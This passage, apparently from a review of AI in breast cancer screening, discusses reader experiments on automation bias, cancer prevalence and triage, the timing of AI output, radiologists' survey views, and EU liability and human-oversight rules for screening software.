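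One possible reason is that readers found some of the false marks reassuring. The three marks on that mammogram had scores of 35, 35 and 10, all below the threshold of 53.4 used to flag cases in ScreenTrustCAD. A reader who is worried about an area may dismiss it after seeing a score of 35. If the reader took that score for a 35% chance of cancer, dismissing the area would be a mistake, because a much lower chance usually justifies a recall. In a commentary, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane warns that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer.

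The order of the readings could also have contributed. Everyone read without AI first, so if readers had become less inclined to recall by the second round, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity would have risen, as both did. A group that read the exams twice without AI would have shown how much the results change between rounds without it. Reading order seems unlikely to explain all of a 32 percentage point fall, but it could explain some of it.

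The readers' gaze changed much less than their decisions. On exams with unmarked cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On exams with false marks, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. When the AI was right, the readers' fixations did not change, according to the researchers' comments in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026).

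Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort, and Pesapane goes further, writing that the visual search "itself contracted". One fewer fixation seems a small change to explain four or five more missed cancers out of 14. Many readers may instead have looked at the cancer and decided against recall because the AI had not marked it. The researchers could help settle this by checking the recordings to see whether the reader looked at each missed cancer, and for how long.

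The experiment still answers part of the question left open by the Dutch one. Readers with AI were more accurate on other exams but found fewer of the unmarked cancers, so there may be a trade-off between the two. The remedy depends on whether the readers missed these cancers through poorer searching or poorer judgement. A programme could address poor searching by asking readers to look over the whole breast before the marks appear, but this would do little for readers who see a cancer and then dismiss it.

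Taib and colleagues recommend that companies set their software to miss fewer cancers, because readers seem able to dismiss false marks. They also recommend against increasing the number of marks, because the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for exams without marks to 34 seconds for exams with four or more. These aims conflict unless the software improves, because a lower threshold adds both true and false marks. However, exams with many marks may be harder to read anyway, so the marks may not have caused the whole nine-second increase.

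### Deliberately wrong suggestions

The Nottingham experiment followed a better-known one from 2023 by Dratsch and colleagues, in which the AI was fake. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an exam looks, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of exams radiologists rated correctly.

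| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the exams correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The figures probably overstate the harm because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, and some of the gap may come from right suggestions preventing mistakes. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not always mean a wrong recall decision, since a radiologist can misjudge how suspicious a cancer looks and still recall the woman.

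The Nottingham experiment improves on this by comparing the same exams with and without AI and by using the real mistakes of a commercial product. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) note in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* that radiologists in earlier experiments tended to follow wrong AI suggestions on both positive and negative exams. The Nottingham readers were misled when the AI failed to mark a cancer, but generally not when it marked healthy tissue, which suggests that the two kinds of error affect readers differently.

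Explanations might reduce the harm. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested six breast radiologists on 200 mammograms, some with deliberately discordant AI results, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Automation bias occurred in 36.1% of the discordant cases. The rate fell to about 17% when the radiologists also saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. This result is promising, but it comes from only six radiologists at one centre. In the commentary, Pesapane is more cautious about such maps because they show where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

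Averages can also hide large differences between readers. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI marks. On images where the AI had missed the abnormality, one radiologist's accuracy was 66.7% without marks and 16.7% with them, while the other two did slightly better with marks. The radiologist whose accuracy fell had also accepted 99% of the correct marks, compared with about 85% for the others. Three readers are too few for a firm conclusion, but it makes sense that a reader who accepts nearly every mark would also trust the AI when it marks nothing.

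The benefits of AI marks probably differ between readers too. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a prospective study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists to a level similar to that of breast specialists. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites a similar pattern with older CAD. In an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues, CAD raised the sensitivity of the least discerning readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six most discerning by 14.5 points.

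European screening readers are mostly specialists who read thousands of exams a year, so they may gain less from marks than general radiologists and lose more when a mark is missing. MASAI is some evidence against this, since its very experienced readers found more cancers with AI, although the marks were only part of what they received.

### How common cancer is in the worklist

Two-thirds of the women in the Nottingham experiment had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. This matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants missed 7% of targets when a target was present in 50% of trials, 16% when it was present in 10%, and 30% when it was present in 1%.

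The same thing happens to experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 exams with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 exams in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers during normal work.

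Al-Bazzaz and colleagues studied this effect with and without AI, using 758 old screening exams from Stockholm, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists, working as first and second readers, read the exams without AI and held consensus discussions. After six weeks, they repeated the process with Lunit's AI scores and marks on the screen. Nobody had told them how common cancer was in the set.

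| Measure | Original screening | Experiment without AI | Experiment with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams flagged | 34% | 59% | 46% | 36% |
| Women with cancer recalled, of 379 | 232 | 307 | 284 | – |
| Healthy women recalled, of 379 | 6 | 124 | 53 | – |

Without AI, the radiologists recalled 75 more women with cancer than the original programme had, and 118 more healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common in the set and subconsciously became readier to flag. This is plausible, but probably not the only explanation. The original readers were different people who knew about symptoms and previous biopsies, and the radiologists in the experiment had no earlier mammograms to compare with. Evans and colleagues' experiment is cleaner evidence that prevalence itself matters, while the Stockholm experiment is a better guide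 to how AI affects readers who have become very ready to flag.

Seeing the AI's results on the screen made the radiologists flag fewer women. Their flagging rate fell from 59%, more than halfway to the AI's 36%. The AI's threshold had been set to match an average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening. The radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women and 23 fewer women with cancer, because they missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had previously missed.

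The first and second readers withdrew 168 flags between them and added only six. Of the withdrawn flags, 57 were on exams of women with cancer. Readers were much less likely to withdraw a flag when they had noticed several signs of cancer or had rated the exam as highly suspicious.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also write that readers wrongly withdrew flags more often for subtle signs, such as distorted tissue, than for clearer ones, such as calcium specks. Their counts support a difference in withdrawals overall, but not in wrong withdrawals. The first reader withdrew 29 of 100 flags on exams with distorted tissue, six of them for women with cancer, and eight of 100 on exams with calcium specks, five of them for women with cancer. The AI may have been giving good advice on many of the subtle signs.

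The researchers distinguish two effects that people often call automation bias. The AI can shift a reader's threshold for recall towards its own, so that one kind of mistake becomes rarer and the other more common. It can also lead a reader to follow wrong advice and so make more mistakes of either kind. A programme might want the first effect, since it would make readers more consistent with each other and could reduce false positives, but not the second. The Stockholm results look mostly like the first effect, as do the Nottingham results for exams with AI errors, where readers recalled fewer women with cancer and fewer healthy women.

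### What prevalence could mean for triage

Triage divides one worklist into two with very different cancer rates. In MASAI, radiologists found cancer in 1 in 14 double-read exams but only about 1 in 1,000 single-read exams. None of the experiments above tested readers on a worklist sorted this way, so what follows is inference.

If the prevalence effect carries over, readers of the low-scoring exams would recall fewer healthy women but miss a larger share of the few cancers. Readers of the high-scoring exams would find a larger share of the cancers but recall more healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect the same. The programme as a whole could improve even if women with low scores were worse off. Suppose 800 women have cancer, 120 with low scores and 680 with high ones, and readers would find 75% of the cancers in each group under ordinary conditions. If triage lowers this to 60% for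 low scores and raises it to 80% for high scores, readers miss 18 more cancers among women with low scores and find 34 more among women with high scores. That is a net gain of 16, so the overall detection rate would not reveal the loss among women with low scores.

The effect may be smaller in practice than in the experiments. One cancer in 14 exams is far below one in two, and AI marks on the high-scoring exams could restrain readers as they did in Stockholm. MASAI's overall false positive rate did not rise. But readers in a triage programme know which worklist they are reading from, whereas the Stockholm radiologists had to work out for themselves that cancer was common. In Córdoba, recalls rose after AI removed the low-scoring exams, which also fits the prediction, although the AI marks there could have caused the rise.

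A programme worried about the low-scoring exams could mix them with others so that readers would not know whether the exam they had opened was low-scoring. The programme would lose some of the convenience of sorted lists, and readers could still tell if the software displayed the exam's score.

### When the AI's opinion appears

Readers can see the AI's opinion as soon as they open an exam, when they ask for it, or after they have made their own judgement. In MASAI, readers knew the AI's score beforehand but saw its marks only after looking at the images without them. None of the mammography experiments above randomised the timing, so there is only indirect evidence on which timing is best.

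Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI's output, and calls this the easiest available protection against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an opinion one has already seen. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the Food and Drug Administration already required radiologists using CAD to interpret the images before looking at its marks. In one study, radiologists then rejected 97.4% of the marks. Reading first may well have protected their judgement, but it did not make the marks useful, and radiologists who reject nearly every mark could easily reject a correct one.

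Reading first does not fully protect against wrong advice either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. Wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate in about 7% of cases, and the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Reliance on the AI increased under time pressure, which is a concern for screening readers who spend less than half a minute on an exam. The effects in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were much larger, but the two studies differed too much in their tasks and in the frequency of wrong advice to attribute the gap to timing.

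In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms with AI and gave reasons for each change. They sometimes changed the BI-RADS category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. Greater confidence without a new look at the image is hard to justify, and it would not show up in a programme that records only final decisions.

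What the software shows may matter as much as when it shows it. A reader who flags a cancer and then sees that the AI has marked nothing may withdraw the flag. The safety net in PRAIM avoids this problem because it only adds flags. The results from Nottingham and Stockholm support such one-sided warnings, because most of the harm there came from readers deciding not to recall. But these warnings can't help readers dismiss false alarms, which was the main benefit of AI in the Stockholm experiment.

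Showing the AI's output only on request would avoid interrupting readers on most exams. They would probably ask for it when they were unsure, so it might help them judge a doubtful area. It would do little to help them find a cancer they had not noticed, because they would have no reason to ask. Gommers and colleagues have begun experiments, again with eye-tracking, that compare showing the output immediately with showing it on request. They are also developing ways to predict when the AI is uncertain, so that the software could show its output only when it is likely to help.

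The most useful comparison would also include a group that sees the AI's opinion only after recording a decision. It would need enough cancers that the AI did not mark to measure how often readers miss them under each arrangement. It would also need to record both the first and final decisions. Otherwise, showing the AI's opinion late could look safe simply because readers had ignored it.

### From the test room to screening

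Decisions in these experiments do not affect any patient's health. Readers may recall more freely because nobody has to undergo follow-up tests, or take less care because a missed cancer harms nobody. They also know that researchers are watching them, in some cases with a camera pointed at their eyes, and may search more thoroughly than they would at the end of a long worklist. The Dutch radiologists recalled 11% of healthy women without AI, compared with about 2% in Swedish screening, so their behaviour had clearly changed before any AI was involved.

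The AI also makes mistakes far more often than it would in practice, and it is hard to know which way this biases the results. Readers who notice that the AI is often wrong may become suspicious of it, so the Nottingham experiment could underestimate how much people would rely on a product that had been right for months. Its readers also had little experience of working with AI. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a decline in its performance after a software update.

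The size of the effect in screening depends on how many cancers the AI fails to mark. Suppose it fails to mark 100 of 1,000 cancers. If sensitivity for those 100 falls by 32 percentage points, as in Nottingham, readers miss 32 more cancers. The marks on the other 900 would make up for this if they raised sensitivity by about 3.6 points. That seems achievable, since sensitivity rose by 5.5 points in the Dutch experiment, although that rise could have been due to chance. If the AI failed to mark 250 cancers, the marks on the other 750 would have to raise sensitivity by almost 11 points. AI marks could therefore help overall despite a large drop in sensitivity for unmarked cancers, but only if the AI rarely misses a cancer that readers would have found.

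The history of CAD is a good reason not to rely on laboratory results alone. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, a reader study from 2003, 19 radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of readings with CAD and 32% without it. They also recalled more healthy women when using CAD. Twelve years later, Lehman and colleagues found that CAD did not improve detection across hundreds of thousands of real exams.

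Programmes could test current AI under more realistic conditions by using Evans and colleagues' method: adding a small number of old exams to the normal worklist, including cancers the AI had failed to mark, and randomly showing or hiding the AI's results. Readers would have to know that such exams existed, but not which ones they were. The main difficulty is that the test exams would have to remain rare enough not to change how people read, so it could take years to collect enough of them to measure a modest effect.

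## What radiologists say in interviews and surveys

Researchers have asked breast radiologists in several European countries where they would place AI in the workflow and what they fear losing. Experiments can measure how a mark on the screen changes a reader's decision, but not these preferences and fears. Many of the radiologists had never used AI in screening, so their answers are largely predictions.

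### What NHS services would need

Kelly and colleagues, whose study appeared in March 2026, also examined how British services could use Google's AI in place of the second reader. They mapped the existing workflow, held workshops with two screening services and interviewed seven radiologists from other services. They report mostly on practical obstacles. Eight of the nine services relied on paper worksheets, which AI can't use, to show which reading step came next. Staff valued the paper as a safeguard against sending a woman the wrong result.

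The national screening software could not record an AI result automatically. It also required a reason for each recall, which the AI did not provide, so if the AI alone flagged an exam, the arbitrators would presumably have to find the reason themselves.

Replacing the second reader with AI would also shift work between professions. Kelly and colleagues estimate that doing so at five services would cut screening readings from 249,916 to 133,943 and raise arbitration readings from 7,740 to 12,408. At some services, radiographers read screening exams but do not arbitrate. Some of the time saved there would be theirs, while the extra arbitration would fall mainly to radiologists.

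The clearest record of what NHS readers distrusted is still Warren and colleagues' survey of their London arbitrators. Their main complaints about the AI concerned harmless calcium deposits and exams with earlier images. Only five of the 21 who answered trusted the AI more than "somewhat". The answers also suggested that training could help readers judge when to trust it.

### What services can tell readers about the AI

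Kelly and colleagues ran the AI live at 12 London sites without using its results in any decisions. The median time from screening to result was 18 minutes for the AI and two days for the first human reading. A programme could therefore choose to show readers the AI's result at any stage, or to hide it.

The AI was flagging too many women, so the researchers adjusted its thresholds, aiming for it to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first human reader. The new threshold just met this target at one service (6.7% against 4.7%), but at the other the AI still flagged 10.0% of women, compared with 4.7% for the first reader.

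An adjustment like this changes how likely a flagged woman is to have cancer. Suppose the AI correctly flags six women with cancer per 1,000 screened. If it flags 11.3% of all women, as it first did at one of the services, about one flagged woman in 19 has cancer. If it flags 6.7% and still catches the same six, about one in 11 does. Readers who had just learned how seriously to take a flag would have to relearn this.

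A service also can't measure the AI's accuracy quickly. The run included 9,266 women, and screening found cancer in only 73 of them. After a few weeks, a service could tell its readers how often the AI flags exams, but much less about how often it misses cancers. *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* (Matias and Shetty, 2026), a company article, acknowledges that AI is not "plug-and-play" and needs continuous calibration at each hospital.

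### Who has used AI and who is imagining it

Engström and Viberg Johansson (2024), in *Humans think outside the pixels*, interviewed radiologists at Capio Sankt Göran, the Stockholm hospital that ran ScreenTrustCAD. The radiologists had worked with AI for about a year, according to Uppsala University's *New study on radiologists' experiences of using AI to detect breast cancer* (2024). Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed radiologists who had used AI for tasks such as finding lung nodules and assessing breast lesions.

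Other studies mainly asked about future use. *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2023) surveyed Swedish breast radiologists, and *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024) reports their answers about trust. *Norwegian radiologists' expectations of artificial intelligence in mammographic screening* (Martiniussen, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) and *AI in breast screening mammography* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2022) report similar surveys from Norway and the UK. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* (Jovanović, Vukićević and colleagues, 2026) used group discussions.

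| Study | Country | Method and date | Who answered | Experience with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engström and Viberg Johansson | Sweden | Interviews during ScreenTrustCAD, published 2024 | 7 breast radiologists | About a year in screening |
| Warren and colleagues | UK | Survey after an experiment, published 2026 | 21 of 22 arbitrators | Almost all only in the experiment |
| Chupetlovska and colleagues | Netherlands, Switzerland | Interviews, published 2026 | 18 radiologists at two hospitals | All, in clinical work or research |
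| Högberg and colleagues | Sweden | Online survey, late 2021 | 47 of 105 members of the breast imaging society | 22 had none, 10 a fairly large amount |
| Martiniussen and colleagues | Norway | Survey, published 2023 | 60 of 98 screening radiologists | 49 had little or none |
| de Vries and colleagues | UK | Online survey, May 2020 | 87 of more than 800 screening readers | 37% rated their understanding of AI as good or excellent |
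| Jovanović and colleagues | Serbia | Two focus groups, July 2024 | 9 specialists and 7 trainees | Discussed possible future use |

### Which position they prefer

In the Swedish survey, 21 of the 47 radiologists wanted AI to replace one of the two readers, and 14 wanted it in addition to both. Six chose triage, two would let AI read alone and four did not want it. British readers also approved of replacing one reader and objected to replacing both. They were divided on triage and on AI that readers could consult on demand.

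Workload seems to be an important reason radiologists are positive about AI. Of 45 Swedish radiologists, 33 had at least occasional difficulty finding time to read screening exams, and those with more difficulty tended to be more positive about AI. In Norway, 70% of surveyed radiologists saw shorter reading time as a potential benefit. The time saved may be less than they hope, since Hovda and colleagues estimate that removing one reader would free less than 5% of radiologists' time at Norwegian breast centres.

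The weak support for triage is hard to interpret. The British questionnaire described triage as AI clearing exams without a human reading them, whereas in MASAI a radiologist read every exam. The Swedish survey also took place well before MASAI's first results in 2023, so its respondents might answer differently now.

The radiologists at Sankt Göran preferred using AI as a complementary reader over using it as an independent one. Experience may have made them more cautious, or they may have liked the arrangement they knew, in which AI was added to two human readers. The hospital still later replaced one of those readers with AI. Its radiologists had been working evenings and weekends to clear backlogs, and the change ended this, according to Healthcare in Europe's *One AI, one radiologist*. Keeping two human readers as well as AI is harder to justify when it means radiologists have to work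 weekends.

Some radiologists would rather have AI check their work. One British respondent suggested running it on every exam that readers had judged normal, before the results went out. This resembles the safety net later used in Germany. Half of the radiologists questioned in Amsterdam and Zurich wanted AI to verify their findings. But most of them also wanted its output instantly or already on the screen while they were reading, which would make it harder to form an independent judgement first.

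### What they would check when AI disagrees

Radiologists at Sankt Göran told Engström and Viberg Johansson that they were comfortable handling ambiguous and wrong AI results, but one respondent to the Swedish survey complained that going back to harmless findings "made the work slower and disrupted the work pace". In Norway, 45% of respondents expected disagreements between radiologists and AI to be a challenge.

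A Serbian specialist described using AI as a check after judging an exam benign, but said "my opinion would be decisive". In cases of doubt, the Serbian radiologists would generally turn to both AI and a colleague. One coordinator, who had five other radiologists at her centre, valued a colleague's help more than AI's. Another participant worked in a small town where only one person reads each exam, usually at night and often on Sundays, so AI might be the only second opinion available.

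About half of the British readers thought first and second readers should have access to the AI's opinion, but 68% thought arbitrators should. The readers preferred a marked area on the image to a score or a heat map. A mark shows arbitrators where to look, but the London experiment showed that a misplaced mark can easily lead them to dismiss a cancer.

The Swedish radiologists rated which information would help them decide how far to trust an AI assessment:

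| Information | Share who would find it helpful |
|---|---|
| How the system continues to learn after its introduction | 83% |
| What data the developers trained it on | 77% |
| What in the image led to the score | 74% |
| What would have to be different for another score | 60% |
| The underlying code or algorithms | 36% |

Only the explanations of the score would help a reader with a particular exam. The other information is about the product in general, and some respondents thought radiologists should not have to examine it once regulators had approved the product. One pointed out that few radiologists understand the physics of MRI either. But readers can't learn from approval how the AI performs on their own machines, and several respondents wanted local testing or first-hand experience before they trusted it.

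Of the Swedish respondents, 53% would trust AI assessments to a high or fairly high degree, and 38% were unsure. One respondent would trust them on easy exams, but much less when the breast tissue was difficult to assess. Such trust could support triage, where AI picks out the clearly normal exams, but is less useful in arbitration, which exists largely for exams that are hard to judge.

### Reading volume and skill

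One Swedish radiologist worried about losing knowledge of the "normal breast as background". Healthy breasts vary a great deal, and readers learn what is unusual by seeing thousands of normal ones. AI's position in the workflow affects how much of this practice they would lose. Replacing one of the two readers with AI roughly halves the number of readings radiologists do but leaves the mix of exams unchanged. In MASAI's form of triage, a person still reads each low-scoring exam once. The worry is most justified when nobody reads the low-scoring exams, as in the AITIC study in Córdoba, where radiologists saw about a third of all exams.

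British readers must read at least 5,000 screening mammograms a year, according to de Vries and colleagues. Kelly and colleagues estimate that replacing the second reader with AI would remove 46% of screening readings. Someone now at the minimum would drop to about 2,700, so the programme would have to concentrate the reading among fewer people or lower its requirement. In the Swedish survey, 18 of 47 radiologists read more than 10,000 exams a year and could lose half without falling below the British minimum. Another 18 read between 5,000 and 10,000, and losing half would put them below it.

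Radiologists also disagree about whether they would welcome spending the freed time on more biopsies and patient contact. One Swedish respondent said that whole days of ultrasounds and biopsies with worried patients would be hard. A radiologist involved in the NHS research, quoted by Imperial College London, welcomed more time for biopsies and for working with patients. The appeal of this change probably depends on whether AI also increases recalls. One British reader expected that more recalls would leave radiologists to "cope with the fall out at assessment clinics".

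Few radiologists seem to fear for their profession. Those at Sankt Göran did not think AI would undermine it. In the Swedish survey, 15 respondents expected AI to strengthen the breast radiologist's role, 12 expected AI to weaken it and 20 expected no effect. Only four of the 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich mentioned job losses, while seven raised the risk of depending too much on AI, mostly as a future problem. One of the 18 thought AI would make them more alert, because they would want to catch its mistakes.

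### How trainees would learn

Two of the radiologists interviewed by Chupetlovska and colleagues feared that trainees who always had AI support would not develop confidence in their own judgement. One compared this training to learning to drive only in automatic cars. The Serbian radiologists were more hopeful, and thought AI could help train young colleagues where there were too few radiologists.

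Both views are plausible, and which is right may depend on when trainees see the AI's result. Recording a judgement first gives them practice and immediate feedback, though the feedback will sometimes be wrong. If they see the result from the start, they get less practice at searching an unmarked image. None of these studies tested how trainees learn with AI.

Triage could also mean that new radiologists see far fewer clearly normal exams, a problem that interviewees didn't mention. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read low-scoring exams alone. If a programme adopted the same rule, its newest readers would work only on the double-reading list, unless they read low-scoring exams alongside an experienced colleague, which would use up some of the time that triage saves.

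### Stated views and observed behaviour

Radiologists' statements about trusting AI are a poor guide to what they do. Half of the Swedish respondents expected to trust AI, but panels at Sankt Göran recalled women far less often when only the AI had flagged them than when only one radiologist had. London panels overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer. The Serbian radiologists said they would always put their own opinion first, but readers in the Nottingham experiment missed many cancers they had previously found when the AI left them unmarked. Comments in the Swedish survey suggested that inexperienced colleagues were most at risk of overconfidence in AI, but the Nottingham readers were very experienced. Practical details can matter more than trust or distrust. German radiologists left the AI viewer partly because another viewer had a better zoom function.

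The comparison is imperfect because different people answered the questions and read the exams. A low recall rate can also reflect good filtering, so it doesn't prove that the Swedish respondents were wrong about themselves. But someone who has never worked with AI cannot easily predict how a missing mark will affect a decision made in 25 seconds. The question is also vague, since people may have different products in mind. Högberg and colleagues did not define trust, and one respondent wrote that the answer depended entirely on the system.

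Small numbers make the rankings uncertain too. In Sweden, replacing a reader led the next most popular option by only seven votes, and more than half of the society's members did not reply. About one in ten British readers answered, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to do so. The interviews are more useful for finding concerns than for measuring how common they are. When two of 18 radiologists raise a worry about trainees, the other 16 may share it without mentioning it.

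Most of the surveys also predate the main trial results. None of these studies included radiologists from the Danish or German screening programmes, where AI has been in routine use since 2021 and many readers could now answer from experience.

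## Who is responsible under each arrangement

Suppose a screening programme tells a 58-year-old woman that her mammogram is normal. Fourteen months later she finds a lump, which is a 25-millimetre invasive cancer. Two experts re-examine the mammogram and both can see the cancer.

Radiologists tend to say that the final decision on an exam is theirs, and this is broadly the legal position in European countries for exams that a person has read. But a woman's legal claim over her exam would differ considerably depending on where the programme had placed the AI, because the position determines who made the decision, what evidence of it remains, and whether the manufacturer had approved that use. No European court seems to have ruled on such a case yet, so parts of this analysis rest on legal argument.

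### The rules that already apply

In most countries, a woman whose cancer was missed can get compensation only if she shows that the reader fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that the delay harmed her. Both can be difficult to prove, because many interval cancers are barely visible on the earlier images, and experts who know where the cancer appeared see more than the reader could have. If the reader works for a public hospital, the claim is normally against the hospital.

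Sweden, Denmark and Norway compensate injured patients through insurance schemes that do not require proof of negligence. In Sweden and Denmark, a central question is whether an experienced specialist would have avoided the injury. These schemes take some pressure off individual radiologists, although health authorities can still investigate them.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer of screening AI to state the product's intended purpose in the instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation, and an independent body checks the evidence before the product goes on sale. The AI's position in the workflow is therefore part of what the manufacturer needs approval for. Vara, for example, needed separate certifications for its AI as a second reader and for exams that no radiologist reads. A hospital that used a product in a position its manufacturer had not intended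 would weaken any claim against the manufacturer. Under the Regulation, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market also takes on the manufacturer's obligations. It is debatable whether a hospital does that simply by using the software differently.

The new Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) makes it easier to claim against manufacturers, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It expressly counts software as a product, which lawyers had disputed under the 1985 directive it replaces. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, but the injured woman must still prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively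 difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. A radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her.

The directive applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, so the old rules still cover most of the software now in use. A wrong result alone does not make a product defective. Every AI product misses some cancers, and one that misses no more than its instructions lead users to expect is arguably as safe as the public is entitled to expect. The woman would have a stronger case if an update had made the software worse, or if it had failed on a mammography machine that the manufacturer claimed to support. The European Commission proposed common rules for negligence claims involving AI but withdrew them in 2025, so national law still governs those claims.

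Neither the new directive nor the EU's AI Act applies in Great Britain, where an NHS trust would normally be the defendant in a negligence claim.

### Human oversight duties from August 2028

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties on how people work with AI. It treats AI medical devices that need an independent check before sale as high-risk, and these should include screening products. The main duties for such devices were due to start in August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 August 2028.

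From then on, manufacturers will have to design their products so that people can oversee them effectively. The rule, which the European Commission has posted online as *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output in any situation, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The article does not mention the opposite error, under-reliance, although arbitration panels have dismissed AI flags on real cancers.

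Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's rule places most of the burden on manufacturers and does too little about the setting where people use AI. They also question whether making people aware of automation bias is enough. Screening supports their first point. A manufacturer can decide how the AI's marks look, but the screening programme decides how many exams a radiologist reads in a session, how the worklist is sorted, and whether readers record a judgement before they see the marks.

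Hospitals and screening programmes have separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep any automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be much too short for screening, because most programmes invite women only every two years and the woman in the example found her lump after 14 months. A suitable period would presumably cover at least the whole screening interval and the time a woman has to bring a claim.

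Article 26 also requires some organisations to tell people that AI has helped make a decision about them, but this duty applies to a separate list of high-risk uses that would not normally include a screening device. Unless another rule or the programme's own policy requires disclosure, a woman might never learn that there was an AI result to ask for.

Products on the market before August 2028 are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change, though lawyers could disagree about whether this includes every public hospital. The exemption may not last long for screening products, because companies update them often, as Vara did during PRAIM.

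These duties could still change. By August 2027, the Commission must specify which of them it will limit because the medical device rules already offer equivalent protection. These may include manufacturers' human oversight duties, but not hospitals' duties under Article 26. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 could go further by making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). For now, the AI Act's requirements apply directly to these devices, as Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify them, points out.

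The European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on the reform, as reported in Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. On 3 December 2026, the day of the committee's vote, the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members test products for a living, so it has an interest in the outcome. According to a progress report by the Council of the EU (2026), the full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027.

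The EU AI Act already requires hospitals to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though since July 2026 it has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level. Enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

### The same missed cancer under four arrangements

The table covers responsibility for a woman's exam under four arrangements. The "settled" column describes the position in most European countries, excluding the Nordic insurance schemes.

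| Arrangement | What happened | What the record can show | Settled | Still argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage to a single reader | The AI gave a low score, and one radiologist passed the exam | The score, the reader, the decision and often the reading time | The hospital answers for a careless reading | Whether the programme is also at fault for the way it organised the reading |
| AI as second reader | A radiologist passed the exam, the AI flagged it, and a panel dismissed the flag | Each opinion, the AI's mark and the panel's decision, but perhaps no reason | The panel may overrule the AI, but must do so with proper care | How strongly a dismissed flag suggests carelessness |
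| Concurrent aid | The AI left the cancer unmarked, and the radiologist passed the exam | The AI's output and the final decision, but usually not the reader's first impression | The radiologist's duty to read the whole image remains | Whether the missing mark makes the manufacturer liable |
| No human reading | The AI scored the exam below the cut-off, and nobody opened it | The score, the cut-off and the software version | No radiologist misread the exam, and the programme needs a product intended for this use | Whether anyone was negligent, and whether the miss was a product defect |

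In triage, a low AI score does not excuse a radiologist who overlooks an obvious cancer, because the programme kept a human reader to catch what the AI missed. The radiologist is also harder to defend than under double reading. When two readers have independently judged a mammogram normal, the hospital can argue that a competent reader could easily have missed the cancer. A low AI score supports that argument less strongly, because software and radiologists tend to miss different cancers.

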